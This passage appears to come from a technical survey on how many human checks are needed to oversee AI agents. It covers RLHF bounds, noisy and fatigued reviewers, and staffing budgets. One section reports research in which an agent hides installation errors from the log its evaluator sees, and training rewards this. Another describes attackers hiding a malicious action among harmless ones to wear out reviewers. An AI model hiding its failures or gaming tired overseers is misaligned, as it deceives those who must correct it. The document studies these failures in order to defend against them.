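Wu and colleagues also show that a fixed set of order 1/ε comparisons can be enough, instead of the usual 1/ε², where ε is the shortfall on the penalised objective. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the required number contains the factor 6ηe^(2η+1), which is about 120 for η = 1 and 1.8 million for η = 5. Their result is therefore most useful to a developer who wants the model to stay close to the reference, for example because the estimated rewards are unreliable for unusual responses.

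### When rewards cover a wide range

The 1/ε² rate doesn't show how the number of comparisons depends on the reward range R, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. In online RLHF, the developer collects new comparisons during training. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), all earlier bounds for this setting under the Bradley–Terry model grew exponentially with R. Large ranges arise when a question has one correct answer, because people almost always prefer that answer.

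The exponential arises because several earlier algorithms compare each new response with one from the reference model. Once the trained model is much better than the reference model, its responses are preferred almost every time, even if they are still far from the best.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm replaces the opponent in stages. It first trains a policy against the reference model, then uses that policy as the opponent in the next stage, and repeats this for about R stages. A policy can beat a weak opponent by a fixed amount without being nearly optimal, so each stage produces a stronger opponent. By the last stage, the opponent is good enough that comparisons with it are informative. The algorithm uses on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons in total, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the set of possible reward functions.

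This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the dependence on ε is still 1/ε². The algorithm changes which pairs people see, which avoids the extra queries that uninformative pairs required. The new bound isn't always smaller. If the older factor is e^R, then at R = 10 it is about 22,000, while R⁷ is 10 million. As R increases from there, R⁷ becomes the smaller factor only above about 21.5.

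An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter language model supports the explanation, although a preference model replaced human judges. Chen and colleagues trained the model with a standard method and varied only the source of the second response in each pair. When both responses came from the current model, its win rate against the original model rose from 87.0% after the second round of training to 91.2% after the third. When one response came from the original model, it rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%.

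### Ruling out one answer

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses such *complementary labels*, which each name one wrong answer, to estimate how often an AI system is right. Every question has K possible answers, each assigned to a different specialist. For each question, one specialist chosen at random says whether their assigned answer is correct. A "yes" is an ordinary label, and a "no" is a complementary label.

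Let A be the system's accuracy and q the probability that it avoids the ruled-out answer. If the system is right, it always avoids that answer. If it is wrong, the specialist has ruled out its particular answer with probability 1/(K − 1). So 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and the estimate of accuracy is

Â = (K − 1)q̂ − (K − 2),

where q̂ is the observed share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out answer. For example, if there are four options and the system gives the ruled-out answer on 20 of 300 questions, its estimated error rate is 3 × 20/300 = 20%.

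Multiplying by K − 1 makes the estimate right on average but also magnifies the noise. With 100 options and 100 complementary labels, a single match between the system's answer and a ruled-out one lowers the estimate by 99 percentage points. The variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n for n complementary labels, compared with A(1 − A)/n for n ordinary ones. Matching the precision of one ordinary label therefore takes

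1 + (K − 2)/A

complementary labels. This number grows in proportion to K and is largest for inaccurate systems.

| Possible answers | System 90% accurate | System 50% accurate | System 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 17 | 41 |
| 16 | 16.6 | 29 | 71 |
| 100 | 110 | 197 | 491 |

Yin and colleagues checked the formula on standard tests, creating complementary labels from the known answers. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and the system was about 78% accurate, the standard deviation of the estimate was 2.4 percentage points with 300 ordinary labels and 8.0 with 300 complementary ones. The formula predicts almost exactly this ratio. They also combined the estimates from the two kinds of label, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. On a set of medical abstracts, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.96 points with ordinary labels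 alone to 0.73.

The specialist must be chosen at random. If specialists ruled out only the answers that are easiest to exclude, a system that never gives those answers would get an estimated accuracy of 100%, however often it was wrong. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't directly apply to open-ended work such as writing a reply.

A firm that wants to test only one system can use fewer questions by asking the specialist responsible for the answer the system gave. The specialist's "yes" or "no" shows whether the system was right, so each question is as useful for this test as a full ordinary label, however many options there are. Random questions are more useful when the firm wants to score many systems on the same data, because the labels don't depend on what any of the systems answered.

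Complementary labels can also help a learner choose among N candidate policies. Whenever a policy's answer matches the ruled-out one, the random-query algorithm can count this as K − 1 mistakes, for the same reason that it divides losses by the probability of a query. The average squared estimate then grows by a factor of at most K − 1, so the guarantee on expected regret becomes

T√(2(K − 1) ln N / m).

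The number of queries for a given regret target therefore rises by a factor of at most K − 1. With a hundred policies and a target of 0.01 per action, the number rises from 92,000 ordinary labels to about 276,000 complementary labels if there are four possible answers, and to about 829,000 if there are ten.

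## Allowing for overseers who err, are biased or tire

Almost every query count so far assumes that the overseer's answers are correct. Real reviewers misread cases, share blind spots and get tired. If their mistakes are random, a firm can make up for them with more queries. But if they hide the difference between a good policy and a bad one, regret grows in proportion to T no matter how many queries the firm makes.

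### Random mistakes

Suppose the overseer gives the wrong yes-or-no answer with probability q, independently each time. If a policy's true loss in a round is ℓ (0 or 1), its apparent loss according to the overseer is on average

q + (1 − 2q)ℓ.

The first q is the same for every policy, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them, leaving the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2q. If the overseer is wrong 30% of the time, a policy that is better by 10 percentage points appears better by 4.

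The learner can simply run the random-query algorithm on the answers as they come. Audibert and Bubeck's guarantee of T√(ln N / (2m)) then applies to the apparent losses. True regret is apparent regret divided by 1 − 2q, so an average regret of ε requires

m = ln N / (2ε²(1 − 2q)²).

Resler and Mansour (2018) prove the corresponding result in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* for a learner that sees a noisy loss for every policy in every round. The factor of 1/(1 − 2q) in regret is unavoidable in this setting, and the learner doesn't need to know q.

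The lower bound rises by the same factor. In the two-world argument, the overseer's mistakes shrink the bias γ to (1 − 2q)γ, so each answer adds about 8(1 − 2q)²γ² to the relative entropy instead of 8γ². More generally, a yes-or-no answer that is flipped with probability q keeps at most a fraction (1 − 2q)² of its relative entropy (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015, *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*).

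The table shows the number of queries for an average regret of 0.01 with a hundred policies. The lower bound is for six kinds of action, as before.

| Error rate q | Multiplier 1/(1 − 2q)² | Lower bound | Enough for expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 940 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 1,500 | 36,000 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 5,900 | 144,000 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 94,000 | 2.3 million |

The last figure is more than the agent's million actions. Even if an overseer with q = 0.45 checked every action once, the guarantee would be a regret of about 15,200, above the target of 10,000.

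A firm can estimate the multiplier without knowing any correct answers. If two reviewers judge the same cases and err independently at the same rate q, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The share of cases on which they agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is (1 − 2q)², and the multiplier is the reciprocal of this difference. If they agree on 82% of cases and disagree on 18%, the difference is 0.64 and the multiplier is 1.56. This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

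### When to ask several people

If three reviewers each err 10% of the time and vote, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases, but each case takes three answers. Voting therefore requires 3.4 times as many answers in total as a perfect overseer would, while getting one answer per case on different cases requires 1.56 times as many. At an error rate of 30%, the multipliers are 9.3 and 6.25. A learner should therefore usually query new cases instead of asking several reviewers about the same one.

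Khetan and Lipton (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reach a similar conclusion about training classifiers. With a fixed labelling budget and unlimited unlabelled examples, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer repeatedly, provided the workers' quality exceeds a threshold. Their method estimates each worker's quality from disagreements with the current model, so it doesn't need repeated labels.

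Second opinions help when there are no new cases left to ask about. In the example with q = 0.45, asking three people about every action and taking the majority answer lowers the guaranteed regret from 15,200 to about 10,150, but requires three million answers. Second opinions also help when the answer decides what the agent does now. A firm about to let an agent delete records benefits directly if they lower the chance of a wrong approval from 10% to 2.8%.

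### When some cases are harder to judge

Random mistakes can mislead a learner if they are more common in some cases than in others. Suppose half of all cases are easy and the overseer always judges them correctly. The other half are hard, and the overseer is wrong on them 45% of the time. Policy A is wrong only on 6% of the easy cases, and policy B is wrong only on half of the hard ones.

Policy A's true error rate is 3% and policy B's is 25%. But the overseer's answers contradict A in 25.5% of cases and B in 25%, so B looks slightly better, and more queries make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

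Resler and Mansour study this problem with error rates spread evenly between 0 and ½. If the learner knows the error rate in each round, it can ignore the least reliable answers and keep its regret at order T^(2/3). If it doesn't know the rates, an adversary can make one action much better than another while their noisy losses look identical, and regret grows linearly in T.

Here a second opinion instead helps the firm estimate how often reviewers err. Two independent reviewers would always agree on the easy cases but on only about half of the hard ones. If the firm can tell the two groups apart by features of the cases, it can use how often reviewers agree to estimate an error rate for each group and correct for it.

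### Blind spots

Suppose 5% of payments go to new suppliers, and reviewers approve all of them because the paperwork always looks right. These payments could all be genuine or all be fraudulent, and in each case one of the firm's candidate policies makes no mistakes.

The reviewers give the same answers in both worlds, so the learner behaves the same way in both. If it holds back a share h of these payments, its regret over a million actions is at least 50,000h in the first world and 50,000(1 − h) in the second. Its regret is therefore at least 25,000 in one of them, even if reviewers check every payment. The arrangement fails the observability test. A blind spot covering just over 2% of actions is enough to make an average regret of 0.01 unachievable.

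Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all miss the same errors. The firm needs a different source of evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier or a later complaint from a customer.

### Many sources, each slightly off

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, measure bias by how far a source's preferences depart from those of an ideal judge. The learner attempts a task in each of K episodes, and M sources, such as annotators or automated raters, compare its attempt with one by a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's attempt may differ from the ideal judge's, but these differences add up to at most ω per source over the whole run. Regret measures how much less often the ideal judge would prefer the learner's attempts than those of the best policy.

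Shi and colleagues prove that regret is at least of order

max(√(K/M), ω),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from random variation in the answers, so it falls as the number of sources grows. Over a million episodes and ignoring constants, it is about 316 with ten sources and 100 with a hundred. The second term doesn't depend on M at all.

The proof of the second term uses two actions. The ideal judge prefers the better one to the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½, but every source answers by tossing a fair coin. A source differs from the ideal judge by ω/K whenever the learner takes the better action, so the total difference is at most ω. The answers don't reveal which action is better, so the learner is wrong half the time on average, which gives a regret of ω/2. (This calculation requires ω to be at most K/4.)

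If the total mismatch ω grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, so does the worst-case regret. For example, a lasting mismatch of 2 percentage points makes ω = 20,000 over a million episodes, and the regret can then be at least 10,000. That is an average of at least 0.01 per episode, and adding more episodes or sources doesn't lower this bound. Worst-case average regret can approach zero only if the average mismatch does too. A mismatch is less harmful if the sources underrate all attempts by the same amount, because the best policy still looks best.

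Regret also depends on how the learner combines the answers. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to episodes in which it is very uncertain about the comparison, and its regret grows as √(K/M) + ω. They argue, using earlier work on corrupted bandits, that a standard method treating all answers as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K. For ω = 500, a million episodes and ten sources, these expressions are about 800 and 500,000. However, their algorithm needs a value for ω to set its level of uncertainty, and a firm can't work it out from the sources' answers alone.

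### Answers that are informative only in some contexts

In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to count the queries needed when an overseer is biased in a share α of contexts. He compares two worlds that differ only in these contexts, where the better of two actions in one world is the worse one in the other. The overseer favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. In all other contexts, the overseer is equally likely to prefer either action. Gaikwad concludes that a learner can find the right policy with on the order of 1/(αε²) queries if an oracle tells it which contexts are affected.

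This conclusion is wrong, because the two reversals cancel. Suppose action a is better in the first world, and the overseer favours it with probability ½ + ε. In the second world b is better, but the overseer favours b with probability ½ − ε, and so still favours a with probability ½ + ε. The answers have the same distribution in both worlds, so the relative entropy is zero. The construction is therefore another blind spot: querying the oracle doesn't help, and the learner can only guess. The paper's lower bound, which falls exponentially with the number of queries, is true but much too weak.

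The question has a sensible answer if the overseer favours the better action with probability ½ + ε in both worlds. With α = 5% and ε = 0.1, a majority vote needs about 230 informative answers to identify the right world with 99% reliability. A learner that can recognise informative contexts before it asks needs just those 230 queries. If it asks at random and learns afterwards which answers were informative, it needs about 4,600. If it never learns which were informative, the average bias in the answers falls to αε, and the same test needs about 92,000 queries.

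Gaikwad's formula corresponds to the figure of 4,600 even when the learner has the oracle, because it counts every context the learner sees as a query, including those it skips. The smaller number is what matters for an oversight budget, so it can help to find out first where reviewers' judgements are informative.

### A reviewer who sees only the log

An agent can also affect what its overseer sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In one of their examples, an agent that has to install software can redirect error messages away from the log, which is all the evaluator sees.

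Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds half the time and a success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −5 because it takes longer to find, and not trying is worth 0. On average, honest logging is then worth 1 and hiding errors is worth 0.5.

An empty log could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it didn't try. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure has probability p, an empty log looks worth −5p. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 3 − 2.5p on average. This is more than 1 whenever p is below 0.8, so training rewards the agent for hiding its errors unless the evaluator is very suspicious of empty logs. More comparisons don't change this, because they only give a more precise estimate of how good the logs look.

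Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, minus the amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. If training selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, the evaluator must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. They call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. When an agent gives up true value to avoid being underestimated, they call it *overjustification*. For example, an agent might fill the log with unwanted detail because the evaluator would otherwise assume it had done nothing.

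The learner can do better if it knows what evaluators see and what they believe about what they can't see. In simulations with a synthetic evaluator, Lang and colleagues gave the learner this knowledge in four settings where the standard method failed, and it found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the feedback was still ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. No number of comparisons could reveal how much the evaluator minded that setting. The direct remedy is to give reviewers the missing information, for example by recording errors somewhere the agent can't alter.

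### More escalation, less safety

If reviewers become less careful as their workload grows, each extra query can make their other answers worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those above a threshold.

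The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among its first C reviews. After that, its chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through because the guard didn't escalate them or the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at best rate | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
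|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action is worse because reviewing harmless ones uses up the reviewer's attention. If 20 dangerous actions arrive while the reviewer's reliability is falling, one extra routine review beforehand causes the reviewer to miss 0.4 more of them on average.

An attacker can exploit this by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. With C = 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, an attack that uses 50 harmless actions has a 40% chance of success. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails with fewer than about 100 harmless actions but has an 80% chance of success with 250.

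The result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, not from a study of human reviewers, and the percentages depend on a small set of difficult actions labelled by one person. The study also reports only moderate agreement among three reviewers about which actions are risky, but those reviewers were language models playing different roles.

Fatigue also limits how much a learner can learn in a day. Suppose a reviewer makes no mistakes in the day's first 25 cases. The error rate then rises by 2 percentage points per case until, after 50 cases, every answer is a guess. If the cases come in random order and the learner gives every answer equal weight, m answers with an average error rate of q are worth m(1 − 2q)² correct ones. By this measure, 25 reviews a day are worth 25 correct answers, 38 are worth 31, and 100 are worth 14. If the reviewer's level of fatigue were known, the learner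 could give later answers less weight. Extra reviews would then do no harm, but a day's answers would never be worth more than 33 correct ones.

### What researchers have measured

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all. It reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined over time. The data don't show whether the reviewers' decisions were correct, so part of the rise in approval could come from better agents or from reviewers learning which changes to trust.

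Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, typically because users had switched off prompts that could number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Incident reports leave out sessions where nothing went wrong, so these figures don't give an error rate.

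People also miss mistakes when they have few tasks to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies with twelve participants each. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent on set tasks, and 16 of their 31 completed attempts were wrong. In the third, a new interface helped participants find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Reviewers are unlikely to make such mistakes independently, because the same plausible account can mislead all of them.

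None of these studies measures how accuracy changes with the number of agent actions a person has reviewed, and Turan knew of no such fatigue curve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) collected 960 approval decisions from 80 volunteers to compare four interfaces, but each person made only 12 decisions, too few to show much about long shifts.

A firm can measure its reviewers' error rate by hiding cases with known answers at random points in their queues. If the rate is near 10%, about 140 such cases at a given workload are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. The firm has to establish the answers by a more thorough method than ordinary review, or the test will miss the same errors that the reviewers miss.

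## Turning the bounds into a budget for human and AI-assisted oversight

The bounds give a number of queries, but a firm has to hire people. It can get from one to the other in five steps:

1. Fix the regret target and list the candidate policies. The firm in the running example wants an average regret of at most 0.01 over a million actions, measured against the best of its hundred approval rules.
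2. Choose the bound that fits the feedback. One verdict on a payment scores all hundred rules, and salaried reviewers cost the same however many cases they judge, so the bound for free but limited queries applies. It gives 92,000 queries. If a verdict scored only the rule the agent followed, the firm would need about 22 times as many.
3. Correct for random errors. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the firm needs 1.56 times as many queries, or 144,000.
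4. Multiply by the time per check. At 5 minutes each, 144,000 checks take 12,000 hours. At 2 hours each, they take 288,000.
5. Compare the hours with capacity. If a reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year judging cases (an assumption), the firm needs 8 reviewers for five-minute checks and 192 for two-hour ones.

A firm with too few reviewers can start from the number it has and solve for the expected regret it can guarantee. The last two rows of the table show the results for a team of four.

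| | 5 minutes per check | 2 hours per check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed, no errors | 5 | 123 |
| Reviewers needed, 10% errors | 8 | 192 |
| Checks by four reviewers in a year | 72,000 | 3,000 |
| Average regret guaranteed by four reviewers, 10% errors | 0.014 | 0.069 |

Time per check affects staffing most in this example because it varies by a factor of 24. For an equal percentage change, though, the regret target matters more. Halving the time per check halves the staff, while doubling the target from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the staff to a quarter. A firm whose checks take two hours could keep the staff planned for five-minute checks if it loosened its target to about 0.049. The number of policies has little effect. Using Audibert and Bubeck's sharper guarantee would cut all the staffing figures to about a quarter.

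AI assistance can reduce the time per check, but it may also change how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose an assistant summarises the evidence and cuts a two-hour check to 30 minutes. If reviewers still err 10% of the time, the firm needs a quarter of the original staff. If their error rate rises to 20%, it needs 44% of the original staff, and at 30% the extra queries cancel the saving. This calculation assumes that errors stay random, but a misleading summary could cause every reviewer to make the same error.

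### Letting AI choose what people check

AI can also pick the cases that people see. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, proves a limit on how much this can help. An AI system screens K records cheaply, and people verify at most B of them. A share p of the records is informative, meaning that verifying one reveals something about the question at hand. For the firm, these could be the harmful actions. The screen's signal carries J bits of information about whether a record is informative. However the firm uses this signal, the share of informative records among those it verifies is at most

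p + √((ln 2 / 2) × JK / B).

The decision to verify a record gives at most J bits of information about whether that record is informative. People verify only a share B/K of the records, so the mix of informative and uninformative records among those they verify can differ from the overall mix by a relative entropy of at most JK/B bits. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a square-root bound on how far the share of informative records among those verified can exceed the overall share. Adding the overall share to this bound, then multiplying by B and by the information in one informative record, gives the main theorem, which limits how much people can learn from all their verifications.

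Suppose 1% of the firm's million actions are harmful and people can verify 10,000 of them. A perfect screen would supply about 0.081 bits per action. If a weak screen supplies 0.001 bits per action, the formula limits the harmful share of verified actions to 19.6%. Using the relative entropy directly instead of Pinsker's inequality lowers the limit to 6.6%. A screen whose scores follow a normal distribution, with a slightly higher mean for harmful actions, would reach only about 2.5%, which is still two and a half times the share people would find by checking at random.

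Verifying 1,000 harmful actions would take 100,000 random checks. With the weak screen, the minimum is 2,700 checks under the published bound and 23,600 under the tighter version.

Screening more actions eventually adds little benefit. If the firm screened ten million actions with the same normally distributed scores and still verified 10,000, the harmful share would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3%. The benefit keeps growing quickly only if the scores have a heavy tail, so that a larger pool contains a few actions with far more extreme scores. Before buying more screening, a firm can test whether doubling the pool noticeably improves its best few candidates.

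The theorem assumes that records are independent and that nobody designs them to fool the screen. A firm that uses screening to find harmful actions should also keep some random checks, because a screened sample overstates how common harm is and can miss harms the screen doesn't recognise.

### Expert judgements that AI runs can't replace

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask how many expert judgements a firm needs before it releases AI answers without review. In their workflow, one AI model answers a question and another scores the answer. If the score is high enough, the firm releases the answer. Otherwise the first model answers again, and after a set number of rounds the question goes to a human expert.

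The firm wants the error rate among released answers to be at most a, and accepts a probability δ of choosing a release rule that breaks this limit. It also wants the workflow to handle a target share of questions. The procedure may miss that target with probability at most η when some rule reaches it with an error rate of a − Δ or less. Cho and Sun prove that the number of expert evaluations must be at least

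kl(1 − η, δ) / kl(a − Δ, a),

where kl is the relative entropy between two coins. This holds even if the firm can run the AI as often as it likes and choose which answers to send to experts as it goes.

The proof compares two sets of worlds in which the AI behaves identically. The first model always gives the same answer, and the second always passes it. Only the experts' judgements differ, so AI runs add no relative entropy, however many there are. Cho and Sun also spread the wrong answers at random over very many questions, so that a procedure can't succeed by remembering the questions experts have already checked.

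With a limit of 5% and δ = η = 10%, the minimum is 360 evaluations if the true error rate is 3%, 1,560 if it is 4%, and about 6,500 if it is 4.5%. At two hours each, these take 720, 3,120 and 13,000 hours. Improving the AI can therefore save expert time even if it handles no more questions than before, because certifying a lower error rate takes fewer evaluations.

These numbers are far below 92,000 because the firm is checking error rates against a fixed limit, and its cases arrive at random. The 92,000 figure is for a learner competing with the best of a hundred rules while an adversary chooses the outcomes.

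Cho and Sun's method needs more evaluations than the minimum. In simulations with a limit of 10%, it took 600 evaluations when the true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%, compared with lower bounds of about 105 and 3,070. The gap exists partly because the method tests twenty release rules at once and divides the evaluations between two score thresholds.

They also tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, using corrected benchmark answers in place of expert judgements. With 1,000 evaluations and a 5% error limit, the workflow handled 2.5% of new questions on average. With 5,000 evaluations, it handled 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. A simpler rule released an answer after the second model gave scores of at least 0.95 five times in a row. It handled 76.9% of the questions, but 5.7% of its released answers were wrong. The certificate applies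 only while both models and the way they interact stay the same, so a model update requires new evaluations.

### Combining AI scores with human checks

An imperfect AI judge can reduce the number of human labels needed if the firm using it knows how often it is wrong. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider a firm that must decide whether an error rate is p₀ or p₁. For each item, it can buy an AI score, a human label that is always correct, or an AI score followed by a human label. The firm also pays for the items, all of which it must acquire in advance.

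Under the lower bound, any method that keeps both kinds of wrong decision below 1% must collect relative entropy of at least kl(0.99, 0.01), or about 4.5, on average. Ham and colleagues work out how much each kind of query contributes, then find the cheapest mix that reaches this total. The expected cost of any valid method is at least the cost of this mix plus the price of the items.

Suppose the two possible error rates are 10% and 20%, and the AI judge correctly classifies 80% of good items and 80% of bad items. If the true rate is 10%, the queries contribute the following amounts.

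| Query | Relative entropy |
|---|---|
| AI score | 0.0086 |
| Human label without an AI score | 0.0367 |
| Human label after the AI flags an error | 0.0759 |
| Human label after the AI finds no error | 0.0113 |

A human label provides about as much evidence as four AI scores. It provides twice as much as usual if the AI has flagged the item, and less than a third as much as usual if the AI has passed it. A firm that uses only people needs at least 123 labels on average. If the AI scores every item and people check only the flagged ones, 159 scores and 41 labels provide the same amount of evidence.

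Ham and colleagues also designed a method whose cost approaches the lower bound as the allowed error probabilities shrink. They simulated it with these error rates, pricing each item and each AI score at 1. When a human label cost 10, the method was 36% cheaper than using only people, the cheaper of the two single-source methods. When a label cost 5 or 20, it saved about 20% compared with the cheaper single source. It saved nothing at 2 or 50, because the best choice was to use almost only people at 2 and almost only AI at 50. With stricter limits on wrong decisions, the saving reached 39%.

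In this model, about 520 AI scores could supply the required evidence with no human labels, because Ham and colleagues assume the firm already knows how often the AI judge is wrong on good and on bad items. That assumption explains the apparent conflict with Cho and Sun. A firm that doesn't know these error rates has to label a pilot sample by hand and compare the labels with the AI's scores. It still needs human judgement, but can reuse it as long as the AI judge and the kinds of cases stay the same.

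### Dividing checks among unequal tasks

A firm that oversees several AI tasks shouldn't usually divide its checks equally. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study a firm that estimates an average for each task by combining cheap AI predictions with human labels. To minimise the weighted squared error, the number of labels for a task should be proportional to

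√(wA / c),

where w is the task's importance, c is the price of a label, and A is the variation in human answers that the AI predictions don't explain.

In a survey with 68 questions, A varied tenfold, from 0.024 to 0.239, so the hardest question should get about 3.2 times as many labels as the easiest. The time each check takes has a similar effect. A task with two-hour checks should get about a fifth as many labels as an otherwise identical task with five-minute checks, but it will still take 4.9 times as much of the reviewers' time.

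The firm doesn't know A in advance, so the method of Ye and colleagues estimates it from the labels as they arrive. It treats tasks that might still be difficult as if they were. In simulations it matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels, but on the real survey it needed at most 4.5% fewer. The gains are largest when tasks differ greatly in importance, price and difficulty. The method minimises estimation error, so it doesn't directly bound the regret of an agent that acts on the estimates.

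### Reviewers with a queue

Reviewers in the staffing calculation are always busy, which works if checks can wait. If the agent has to wait for each verdict, the firm needs spare capacity. For one reviewer with random arrivals and random review times, a standard formula gives an average wait of u/(1 − u) times the average review time, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 80%, the average wait is four times the review time, or 20 minutes for five-minute checks and 8 hours for two-hour checks. At 95%, it is 19 times the review time, or 38 working hours for two-hour checks.

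A queue also changes which cases are worth sending to experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that outputs a confidence level with each answer. The system can accept the answer or send the question to experts, who are assumed to be always right. It should send the question only if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the price of the review plus the extra delay for later questions.

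The experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. Experts finished a review in 35% of rounds. With these numbers, the best policy never sends an answer for review if it has more than a 69% chance of being right, even when the queue is empty. If experts could finish every review immediately, this limit would be 75%.

The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it sees the correct answer to a question only after the question has been reviewed. If the system relies on simple averages, a few lucky answers at one confidence level can make the model look reliable there. The system then accepts all such answers without review and never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

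Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which sends more questions to experts until there is enough evidence. Regret over T rounds with K confidence levels is then of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. The benchmark has the same queue as the learner, so low regret doesn't mean the firm has enough experts.

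Learning was most valuable when the model's confidence was misleading. Confidence depended on how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. On one set of medical questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time when all 20 agreed. Across the two models in the main medical tests, a system that treated the share of agreeing answers as the model's accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much regret as the best learning method.

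### Agreeing on what counts as a loss

Every budget so far assumes the losses are given. If the firm's lawyers, customers and engineers disagree about how bad each outcome is, they have to agree on that first. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication this could take. N participants, both people and AI agents, start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when, with high probability, any two participants' expected values for each objective differ by at most ε.

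In the worst case, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. For ten objectives, five participants and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,700 bits, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it.

Nayebi proves a larger bound for methods in which the participants first reach a common starting belief and each message changes the evidence only moderately. With D possible situations and a distance ν between the participants' initial beliefs, the log(1/ε) term becomes Dν + log(1/ε). For a thousand situations and ν = 0.1, the bound is about 27,000 bits.

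These bounds count communication, whereas regret bounds count verdicts about actions. Halving ε adds only one bit to the logarithm, while halving a regret target quadruples the queries needed. The difference arises because Nayebi's participants reason perfectly, receive every message without noise, and don't have to estimate anything from random cases. Agreement doesn't guarantee good decisions, since all five participants could agree on a bad objective. A firm needs both agreement on the losses and enough verdicts to act on them.

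Nayebi proves that participants who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling need, in the worst case, at least on the order of 1/ν samples, which is a large number if their beliefs differ only about a very rare event. Random audits have the same weakness. If a dangerous kind of action occurs once in 100,000 actions, 10,000 random checks have about a 90% chance of missing it. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most.

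### What a regret budget doesn't guarantee

Low regret doesn't protect the firm if all hundred rules are bad, so it also needs to know the best rule's error rate. With 92,000 accurate verdicts from the same random checks, the firm can estimate an error rate of 2% to within about 0.1 percentage points. It should set a limit on the error rate as well as on regret, and look for better rules if none meets it.

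A firm that has kept its verdicts can test new rules with little effort, because it can use each verdict about an outcome to score rules written later. But a rule written to fit the recorded cases will look better on them than it is, so the firm should judge it on cases its author hasn't seen.

The firm needs more queries if conditions change during the year. Suppose it wants to do nearly as well as someone who could pick a different rule every quarter. It can start learning afresh each quarter, but it would then need 92,000 queries per quarter, or 368,000 over the year. Starting afresh every month would take 1.1 million queries, which is more than the firm's one million actions.

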